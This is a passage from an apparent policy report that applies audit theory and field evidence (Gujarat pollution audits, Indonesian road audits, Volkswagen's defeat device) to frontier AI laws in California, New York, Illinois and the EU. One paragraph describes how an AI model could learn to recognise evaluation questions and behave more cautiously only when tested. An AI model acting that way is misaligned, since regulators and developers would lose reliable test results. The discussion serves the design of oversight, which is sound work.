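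Plants under the old rules reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

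The following figures, calculated from the trial's results for all pollutants together, show how much the new rules changed.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings above the limit, according to back-checks** | 44% | 39% |
| **Readings above the limit, according to auditors** | 16% | 33% |
| **Share of violations that auditors reported, at most** | 35% | 86% |

The last row is an estimate of the detection probability *d*. It is an upper limit because auditors may have reported a violation in some places where the back-check found none. Even when an audit is certain, a penalty in the one-round game deters a violation only if it exceeds *g*/*d*. If the gain from skipping is 20, the penalty would have to exceed about 57 under the old rules but only about 23 under the new ones. Changing who paid the auditor therefore had the same effect on deterrence as more than doubling the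 penalty.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The reform did not make auditors fully honest, since their readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

The plants also responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

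Pollution fell without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over 10 times the limit. A truthful report was therefore much more likely to bring a severe penalty for the worst polluters than for other plants. This is good evidence that firms respond to detection and penalty together, as the term *dF* in the audit game implies. Honest auditors might have had no effect in a state where the regulator ignored their reports.

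The trial introduced all the new rules together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules when that pay began, and did not jump at other plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could take the money without reporting more accurately. If plants chose their auditors, even an auditor facing back-checks could gain from a reputation for leniency.

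The accuracy pay resembles the "vigilant incentive" that Bova and colleagues proposed for private AI regulators, which takes money back from a regulator that misses unsafe work. But the accuracy pay also penalizes auditors who overstate pollution, so they gain nothing by inventing violations. An AI regulator could copy this only where a second auditor can repeat the first one's measurement. A second auditor can easily rerun an automated test on the same version of a model. But if two expert teams spend a month looking for dangerous abilities and only one finds any, the other may still have worked honestly. Docking its pay would punish bad luck and might encourage both teams to report whatever they expect the other to find.

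Random assignment would also need some adjustment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must do a lot of work to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. This would suit evaluators who need weeks to understand a developer's internal systems. A regulator could assign them for two or three years and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. The Gujarat reform had estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative.

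### More audits

During the auditor trial, the same researchers tested the regulator's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance increased only slightly.

The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. Left to its own judgment, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. To measure the value of this judgment, Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experimental data and simulated other policies. They estimate that a targeted inspection reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This figure depends on the model, whereas the weak effect of the extra inspections is a direct experimental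 result.

The experiment was about which firms to inspect, while the theory that favours random audits is mostly about when to inspect a given firm, so the two need not conflict. A regulator can target likely offenders at dates they can't predict. It can also commit to a total number of audits and still choose which firms to audit.

Choosing among firms matters much less when there are only five. A regulator of frontier AI would instead have to choose where to look within a developer, such as at a rushed test or a monitoring system that staff complain about, and it would need good leads to do so. Even in Gujarat, where inspectors could rely on previous visits, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

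*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied a much larger change in the audit rate, in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each project had a budget of about $8,900, and government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. In randomly selected areas, Olken's field staff told every village before construction began that its project was certain to be audited.

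After the villages had finished their roads, engineers dug holes in each one to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used these data to estimate what each road had truly cost, then compared the estimate with the village's accounts. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so he also had four short roads built under close supervision to learn how much disappears when nobody steals. The AI exercises in which auditors search for a planted objective also test a method on a case where the answer is known.

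The threat of a guaranteed audit reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points, from about 28 to about 20 percent of the total. Olken judged the audits cost-effective. If the effect is proportional to the audit rate, doubling the rate from 4 to 8 percent would have reduced missing spending by only a third of a percentage point. A regulator that starts with very few audits may therefore double them, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that audits don't work.

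The villages had reason to believe the promise of an audit. About two months after the announcement, each received a letter from the audit agency explaining what the auditors would examine. The auditors then visited one village in each area during construction, mainly to show that the threat was real. This roughly follows the theory of commitment, because the agency spent money early and where the other villages could see it.

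A fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Olken found that auditors usually reported procedural faults, such as bad paperwork, and rarely proved theft. Criminal prosecutions were also rare, and the main risk for officials was having an auditor read out the findings at a public village meeting. An audit rate of 1 could not make up for weak evidence and a modest penalty.

Some of the corruption may also have changed form. In the audited villages, relatives of project officials got more of the paid jobs on the road. Olken calls the evidence suggestive, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this shift if favouring relatives is harder to detect than inflating a bill for gravel. A developer facing strict audits of its written test results might likewise put less effort into work that leaves no records.

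Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in others it added an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the average effect on missing spending was small and could have been due to chance. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials, and materials made up about three quarters of the spending.

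The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood officials handed them out, the forms could go mainly to the village elite's supporters. This suggests that staff at an AI developer should be able to report skipped safety work to the regulator without going through the managers whose work is in question.

### Checks that people can see coming

The theory of inspection timing predicts that a firm will behave better around a known inspection date. The US Clean Air Act provides a natural test, because many air quality monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite measurements of the same areas on days with and without monitoring. On average, the air was a little under 2 percent cleaner on monitored days. The gap was larger in periods of high pollution,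 when a city was more likely to break the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days.

A gap of under 2 percent is small, but it is an average over whole areas, which include traffic and other sources that nobody can switch off for a day. The satellites also observe the days the official monitors miss, an advantage that auditors of hidden effort rarely have. Without the satellite data, the official readings would have looked sound. At an AI developer, records that the company cannot alter could serve the same purpose by showing, for example, whether staff reviewed safety alerts as carefully between audits as during them.

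Inspectors can also reveal who they are during a check. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, analysed 178,686 ticket inspections by PostAuto, the largest operator of regional buses in Switzerland. Inspectors caught about 0.6 fare dodgers an hour, and wearing a uniform reduced this by 0.16, or about 26 percent. The company did not assign uniforms at random, so the estimate relies on the assumption that the choice of clothing was unrelated to how many people were travelling without a ticket, after accounting for differences between routes, local populations and earlier inspections.

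The result does not show that plainclothes inspection is better. A passenger who sees a uniform may buy a ticket, which is what the company wants, or may get off and avoid paying on the next bus. Inspectors catch fewer people in both cases. Wallimann and colleagues also calculated which kind of inspection to use where, and recommended plainclothes in 92 percent of cases, but their calculation maximizes catches. A regulator whose minister judges it by its catches would likewise have a reason to choose the inspections that deter least.

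Regulators of frontier AI could use visible and covert checks for different purposes. An evaluation team that staff know is on site may encourage careful work, as the sight of a uniform does. A regulator that wants to know how staff normally work learns more from records of weeks when they expected no visit.

### Repeat violators

In the 2020 version of *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer studied whether the US Environmental Protection Agency's harsher treatment of repeat air polluters is effective, as Harrington's theory suggests it should be. They used records of inspections, violations, fines and investments to estimate how expensive each was for plants. When they simulated a regulator that collected the same total in fines without singling out repeat offenders, pollution damage rose by 164 percent.

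The effect is large and comes from real plants, but nobody has observed the alternative policy. The figure depends on a model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial of the two policies would be.

Escalation also suits air pollution better than frontier safety work. A plant can fix many violations by installing equipment that keeps working and that an inspector can see. The agency also oversees enough plants to learn how they usually respond to a warning. An AI developer's first detected violation might be a skipped test for a catastrophic risk, and a lenient response would be hard to defend.

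### When the product recognises the test

The Volkswagen diesel case shows that *d* can be close to zero when *a* is 1. Each type of car had to pass an emissions test before sale, so an audit was certain. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected the laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. During the test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

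More laboratory tests would not have revealed the excess emissions, because each would have produced the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University found them in 2014 by putting portable instruments in cars and driving on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted 5 to 35 times the limit. The company still blamed technical problems, and admitted to using software that lowered emissions during tests only after regulators refused to approve its next year's diesel models.

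Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States alone. If a laboratory test had one chance in a thousand of revealing the software, the expected penalty would have been only $4.3 million. The road tests raised the probability of detection, *d*, and the threat to withhold approval gave regulators a penalty they could use before proving anything in court.

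The Gujarat trial had a milder version of the same problem. Plants knew the date of the audit visit and could run their pollution controls just for that day. The back-checks made this harder to hide because they measured the same chimney unannounced.

Tests of AI models can fail in the same way even if nobody at the company intends it. During training, a model might learn to recognise certain kinds of question as coming from evaluators and behave more cautiously in response. Its developer could then pass every required test in good faith. An auditor would need something like the road test, such as comparing the model's test results with a sample of its behaviour in ordinary use. If the two differ, the auditor has found a problem without having to show who caused it.

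### Which conditions carry over to frontier AI

The studies of pollution, roads and bus fares had advantages that frontier AI mostly lacks. The table compares three of them with frontier AI.

| | Gujarat audits | Indonesian roads | Swiss buses | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What an auditor measures** | Pollutants in a sample of air or water | Sand, rock, gravel and wages | Whether a passenger has a ticket | Test results and records, with no settled measure of risk |
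| **Standard** | A legal limit for each pollutant | The village's own accounts | A valid ticket | Largely the developer's own framework |
| **Number of cases** | 473 plants | 608 villages | 178,686 inspections | A handful of developers |
| **Repetition** | Three audit visits a year | One road per village | Many inspections every day | A few major releases a year, each of a different model |

The small number of developers makes it very hard to learn from experience. The estimated fall in pollution in Gujarat is based on about 200 plants and has a standard error of 0.10, about half the size of the effect. If five developers varied as much as those plants did, the standard error would be about 0.63, or three times the effect. A regulator could introduce a reform that worked as well as Gujarat's and be unable to distinguish its effect from chance. Measuring each developer more often would help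 only a little, because many of the differences between companies would persist.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked for industries whose conditions resemble those of AI. They compared nine audit regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each one, they rated how uncertain and how severe the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is and how concentrated the market is. They then recorded who designs the audits, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

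Government bodies do more of the auditing where the risks are severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive, and there are few firms, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors do most of it where there are many firms and the checks are routine, as with radio devices and company accounts. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and that private firms could handle standard benchmarks and most audits of governance and security under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff for this.

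The comparison describes who audits today but does not measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that an arrangement is effective when it fits the conditions of its industry. Some of their measures are rough. For example, they judge how much the public cares about a risk by counting news search results, and how uncertain the risk is by the length of the technical standards and the share still in preparation. Their staffing estimate scales the staff of other agencies to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so it is at best a starting point for a much larger industry.

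Aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity show how auditing standards can develop. In these industries, public bodies had continuing access to companies' information and learned from it how to write more standardized guidelines, which over time allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. For frontier AI, it matters that public access came first. Gujarat could rely on private auditors because everyone agreed on how to measure the pollution in a chimney, so a back-check could expose a false report. Without such agreement, a regulator that hands the work to private auditors too early has no good way to check them and misses the chance to learn how.

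The field evidence therefore applies best to narrow duties that resemble the ones in these studies. For example, a second auditor can check whether a developer ran a required test for the promised number of trials. For such duties, the results from Gujarat and Indonesia are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, though not to its size. They are a much weaker guide when an auditor has to judge whether a safety case is convincing.

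### What the trials did not vary

No trial here changed the penalty and then let the regulator adjust its audits, so the penalty paradox remains untested in the field. The Gujarat results show that plants respond to the penalties they expect, as the developer does in Tsebelis's model. But his argument depends on the regulator then auditing less. The regulator in Gujarat had little reason to do that, because about 40 percent of readings were above the limit and it still had many violations to find.

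The villages in Olken's study believed they would be audited and stole less, which supports the claim that a credible promise of an audit deters. But a researcher had arranged the audits with outside money and made sure they took place, so the study didn't test whether regulators would keep such a promise on their own. Regulators without that help may behave quite differently. In Gujarat, the regulator thought the ordinary audit reports were useless and gave them little more than a formal review. Companies had even asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement on the ground that nobody followed up on the reports.

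The trials were also too short to test stability. The Indonesian study followed a single round of road building, and the auditor trial in Gujarat lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the Gujarat trial's effects might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The cycles in the theory would take even longer to appear, because each side needs time to notice what the other has done.

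## Frontier AI laws read as audit rates and penalties

Whether audits deter violations depends on how often they happen (*a*), how likely they are to find a violation (*d*) and the penalty for a violation (*F*). A frontier AI law can set any of these. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all set a maximum fine, but only the Illinois law sets an audit rate.

### California and New York

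California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

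*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessments and the security of unreleased models. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

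SB 53 doesn't specify how demanding the framework has to be, so the developer defines full effort, *e* = 1, for itself. It can change the definition later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Because breaking its own framework is a violation, the developer has a reason to write one that is hard to break. For example, an auditor could find almost no violations of a promise to do "appropriate testing".

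Legislators weakened the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) in its analysis *SB 53*. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer might not have to report a model that escaped its control but injured nobody.

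The final penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers the same companies. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the version the governor signed in March 2026. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can add reporting and publication rules. The bill text from the New York State Senate is also slightly stricter, since a framework must describe "in detail" how the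 developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies to the same companies and has the same maximum fines as New York's law. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

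The audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. The full report goes to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, while the public gets a redacted summary (National Law Review, 2026). The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

A developer that retains its auditor presumably also chooses and pays it. Plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors under the old rules, and those auditors reported at most 35 percent of violations. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that frontier AI auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

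### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors (Mondaq, 2026). AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the Government Operations Agency by 2029. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or take a job if a financial or other interest would likely impair its objectivity. It also may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organizations.

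Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 instead encourages audits by making them relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues the developer over harm from a model. A careful developer gains from this, but a careless one may gain too if audits miss too many violations. Suppose that a developer would save $20 million by skipping safety work but expects to lose $25 million in later lawsuits if it does, so it does the work. Now suppose that a clean audit would halve the lawsuit losses and that an audit misses the skipped work half the time. The expected loss from skipping falls to $18.75 million, so skipping pays even after a $1 million audit fee. If audits caught 90 percent of violations, the expected loss would be $23.75 million and the developer would do the work.

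Days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of their deadlines forward to 2027 and asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's rules. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the group's recommendations, published on November 18, would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters adds that the group wants California to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, as in the Gujarat reform. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* points out that none of these recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

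### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

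The European Commission enforces them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these companies began on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no schedule for the Commission's evaluations.

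| Law | Audit rate, *a* | What *d* depends on | Largest fine in *F* | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | None set | Leaks, incidents and published reports | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | None set | The same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Once a year | An auditor that the developer retains | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General | Audits from January 2028 |
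| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | Voluntary | Standards and independence rules for auditors | None for skipped safety work | Government Operations Agency | Registry due in 2027 |
| **EU AI Act** | At the Commission's discretion | The Commission's access and expertise | 3% of revenue or €15 million | European Commission | Fines from August 2026 |

### What the fines can deter

In the running example (*g* = $20 million, *d* = 0.5), *F* must exceed $40 million to deter the developer, even if an audit is certain.

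| Largest fine | Expected fine if an audit is certain | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois) | $0.5 million | No rate is enough |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | $1.5 million | No rate is enough |
| $10 million (the earlier version of SB 53) | $5 million | No rate is enough |
| 3% of $1 billion in revenue | $15 million | No rate is enough |
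| 3% of $50 billion in revenue | $750 million | 2.7% |

Even if an audit is certain, a single $1 million fine leaves the developer $19.5 million better off. To remove that gain, the Attorney General would have to charge about 40 separate violations, or about 15 if each violation after the first carried a $3 million fine. One skipped test could break several rules, for example if the company also published a false statement about it, but 40 violations is a lot to find in one release. Cutting the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million made no difference for this developer, because both figures are far below $40 million.

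Small fines can still deter violations that are obvious and inexpensive to avoid. Anyone can see whether a company has published its framework, so *a* and *d* are both close to 1, and publishing a document costs much less than $1 million. SB 53 therefore probably gets companies to publish the documents, but it gives them much less incentive to do the work the documents describe.

The European fine looks far stronger, but the audit rate of 2.7 percent depends on how much the developer is assumed to gain by skipping tests. Suppose that a new model raises a developer's revenue of $50 billion by 5 percent. Releasing it a week earlier is then worth about $48 million. If skipping tests saved four weeks, the Commission would need to audit 26 percent of the time, and if it saved 16 weeks, even certain audits would not deter the developer. The Commission may also impose much less than the maximum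 fine. A fine of only 0.3 percent of revenue would raise the required audit rate in the running example from 2.7 to 27 percent.

The largest fine also doesn't deter smaller developers. If a company gains $20 million from an early release, a fine of 3 percent of revenue deters it only if its annual revenue is more than about $1.3 billion. A smaller company may gain less from an early release, but a start-up trying to catch up with its rivals may gain a great deal.

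Fines are only part of *F*. In the running example, lost reputation, lawsuits and delay would together need to cost the developer more than $39 million under Illinois's annual audits, which is less than a one-week delay would cost under the assumptions above. The published audit summary may therefore deter more than the fine if customers or investors react to it. How strongly they would react is unknown, and redactions could hide the most important findings.

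The laws may also work together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers run the same models everywhere. The Commission could likewise learn from an Illinois audit about conduct that breaks European law. If the audit detects half of all violations, imposing the maximum European fine on the $50 billion developer after only about 3 percent of those findings would remove the $20 million gain. This combination is stronger than either law alone, but it depends on the Commission learning enough from a redacted summary to open a case.

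### Who would find a violation

SB 53 gives state officials reports but no routine way to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, says enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state cannot decide how often these sources reveal a violation.

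The budget is also small. For carrying out SB 53 in 2026–27, the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services, and eight positions and $2.2 million for the state Department of Justice, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). In the same budget, the governor proposed slightly more for the emergency office, three positions and $668,000, to help local governments plan for pets in evacuations.

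The two SB 53 requests total $2.8 million. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, that would pay for fewer than three second-level audits a year, even if the state spent it on nothing else. Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff to oversee frontier AI.

Ten positions may be enough for some lawsuits. The Department of Justice requested three positions for a law on illegal online gambling and expected to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. At the same rate, the eight positions for SB 53 could support perhaps three to five cases at once, a fair number with so few developers. But lawyers can act only on violations that somebody has found, and a company may worry less about a fine three years after a release than about a rival's launch next month.

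*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, gives the most detailed advice on implementing SB 53. It defends the law as a response to an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave society exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies are supposed to verify their claims.

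Singer and colleagues argue that California's first decisions will shape its oversight for years. The state must decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

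In the audit game, more detailed frameworks would raise *d*. The report's approach fits a period when nobody knows how to measure the risk well. But most of the verification is still optional, even though the trust is mandatory. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step.

Money alone may not solve the shortage of expertise, because agencies, developers and auditors are competing for the same few people. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

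Auditors depend on developers for more than fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. A regulator with its own computing budget could run such an inquiry without the developer's help. The article also reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, so the Commission at least has outside specialists to consult.

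### Which promises bind the regulator

Illinois comes closest to the commitment the theory recommends. Because the legislature has fixed the audit rate and the developer pays for the audit, an agency cannot quietly stop auditing after several clean years, so the penalty paradox does not arise.

The commitment covers the audit but not the decision to sue, which is up to the Attorney General. If he sued over only one in three proven violations, the expected fine would fall by two thirds. The audit itself could also be hard to enforce. A developer that refused to hire an auditor would be easy to catch, but a second-level audit costs about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. If fines were the only consequence, a company might pay them to avoid a more thorough and expensive audit.

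The Commission, by contrast, can impose a large fine and has wide discretion over audits. It can concentrate on the developer or model that worries it most, as Gujarat's regulator did with the dirtiest plants. But discretion also lets it cut back on audits once companies appear to comply, as Tsebelis predicted. A published minimum number of evaluations each year would limit those cutbacks and still let the Commission choose which developers and models to evaluate. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for reports that are easier to check, though it has not committed to how often anyone will check them.

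A legislature can also withdraw its commitment. California dropped its audit requirement before SB 53 passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit among the act's duties, but the final version of the act has none. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, which gives developers time to seek a similar change there. Any that expect it have less reason to prepare for audits.

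Congress could also replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits under a uniform national standard, according to National Law Review. Such a law could extend the Illinois model nationwide, or weaken it if the federal audits were less demanding. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon and expects the courts to pose the greater danger.

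### The case against heavier audit duties

Frazier and Thierer oppose even the present state laws, arguing in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly state regulations will hobble American innovation and let a few states impose their preferences on the whole country. The auditor's fee does little to support that argument. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers, and 0.002 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion.

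Delay is a better reason than the fee to limit audits. If a developer had to wait a week for an auditor before each release, it could lose $48 million under the earlier assumptions, many times the fee. Users would also wait longer for any benefits from the model. An annual audit need not hold up any release, but California's experts recommend testing at every stage, which might, especially while qualified auditors are scarce. Several overlapping audits would add to the delay, and SB 813 tries to limit this by having the state accept earlier audits that met similar requirements.

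Audits can also leak sensitive information. An auditor has to learn where a developer's security is weak in order to judge it, and a thief could use the same knowledge to steal a model. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect security or trade secrets, and it exempts their confidential reports from public records requests. But customers and investors cannot react to findings they don't see. Letting auditors work on the developer's premises and keep few copies would reduce the risk of leaks without hiding as much from the public.

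The hardest objection to answer is that audits may encourage box-ticking. An auditor in Illinois can give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a weak framework. If the state instead required a detailed list of tests, those tests could crowd out open-ended safety work, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier*, Bailey (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on publishing frameworks, which suggests that many legislators agree.

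Bailey's argument is a strong objection to a fixed list of tests but a weaker one to auditing in general. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without the state having to choose them. The state could also set a few minimum requirements that would not quickly go out of date, such as keeping complete test logs, and let auditors choose some additional tests. Developers could not prepare for those tests by working through a list, but the state would need to trust the auditors' judgment much more than if they only compared a company's conduct with its framework.

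## The compliance record of frontier developers

State laws now hold frontier developers to safety frameworks that the developers wrote themselves. The developers' record on earlier promises is therefore some guide to what the laws will achieve, although outsiders can see only part of that record.

### What the scoring studies measure

In 2023 and 2024, 16 technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on safety. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking compliance.

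Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that those documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

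OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average was 53. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

The results for individual commitments show that such a score is a poor measure of effort. On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, because one table lists Palantir with full marks where the text lists it with zero.) But a company with excellent security has a reason not to describe it, since the description would help someone trying to steal the weights. On watermarking, which means labelling AI-made images and sound, the average was 92 percent, partly because many of the companies made no such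 material. Every company described what its models could do, but these descriptions also help to advertise the models.

The scores measure disclosure, so readers have to infer effort. A developer that did all the work would score zero if it published nothing, and a convincing account of careless tests could get every point. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments required publication. The scores still have some value, because a company that invents safety work in a public document risks exposure by its own staff.

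For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using public documents and a company survey, and organized it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the institute's summary, the highest grade was a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

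Unlike a count of documents, expert grading can penalize an elaborate framework that would change nothing. But the experts could not watch anyone run a test. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven experts agreed on a C or split between B and D. OpenAI scored highest in the first study and Anthropic in the second, but the studies addressed different questions, so this doesn't show that either company changed.

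### A disputed trigger in OpenAI's framework

It is hard to tell from a score whether a company broke a particular promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking one when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

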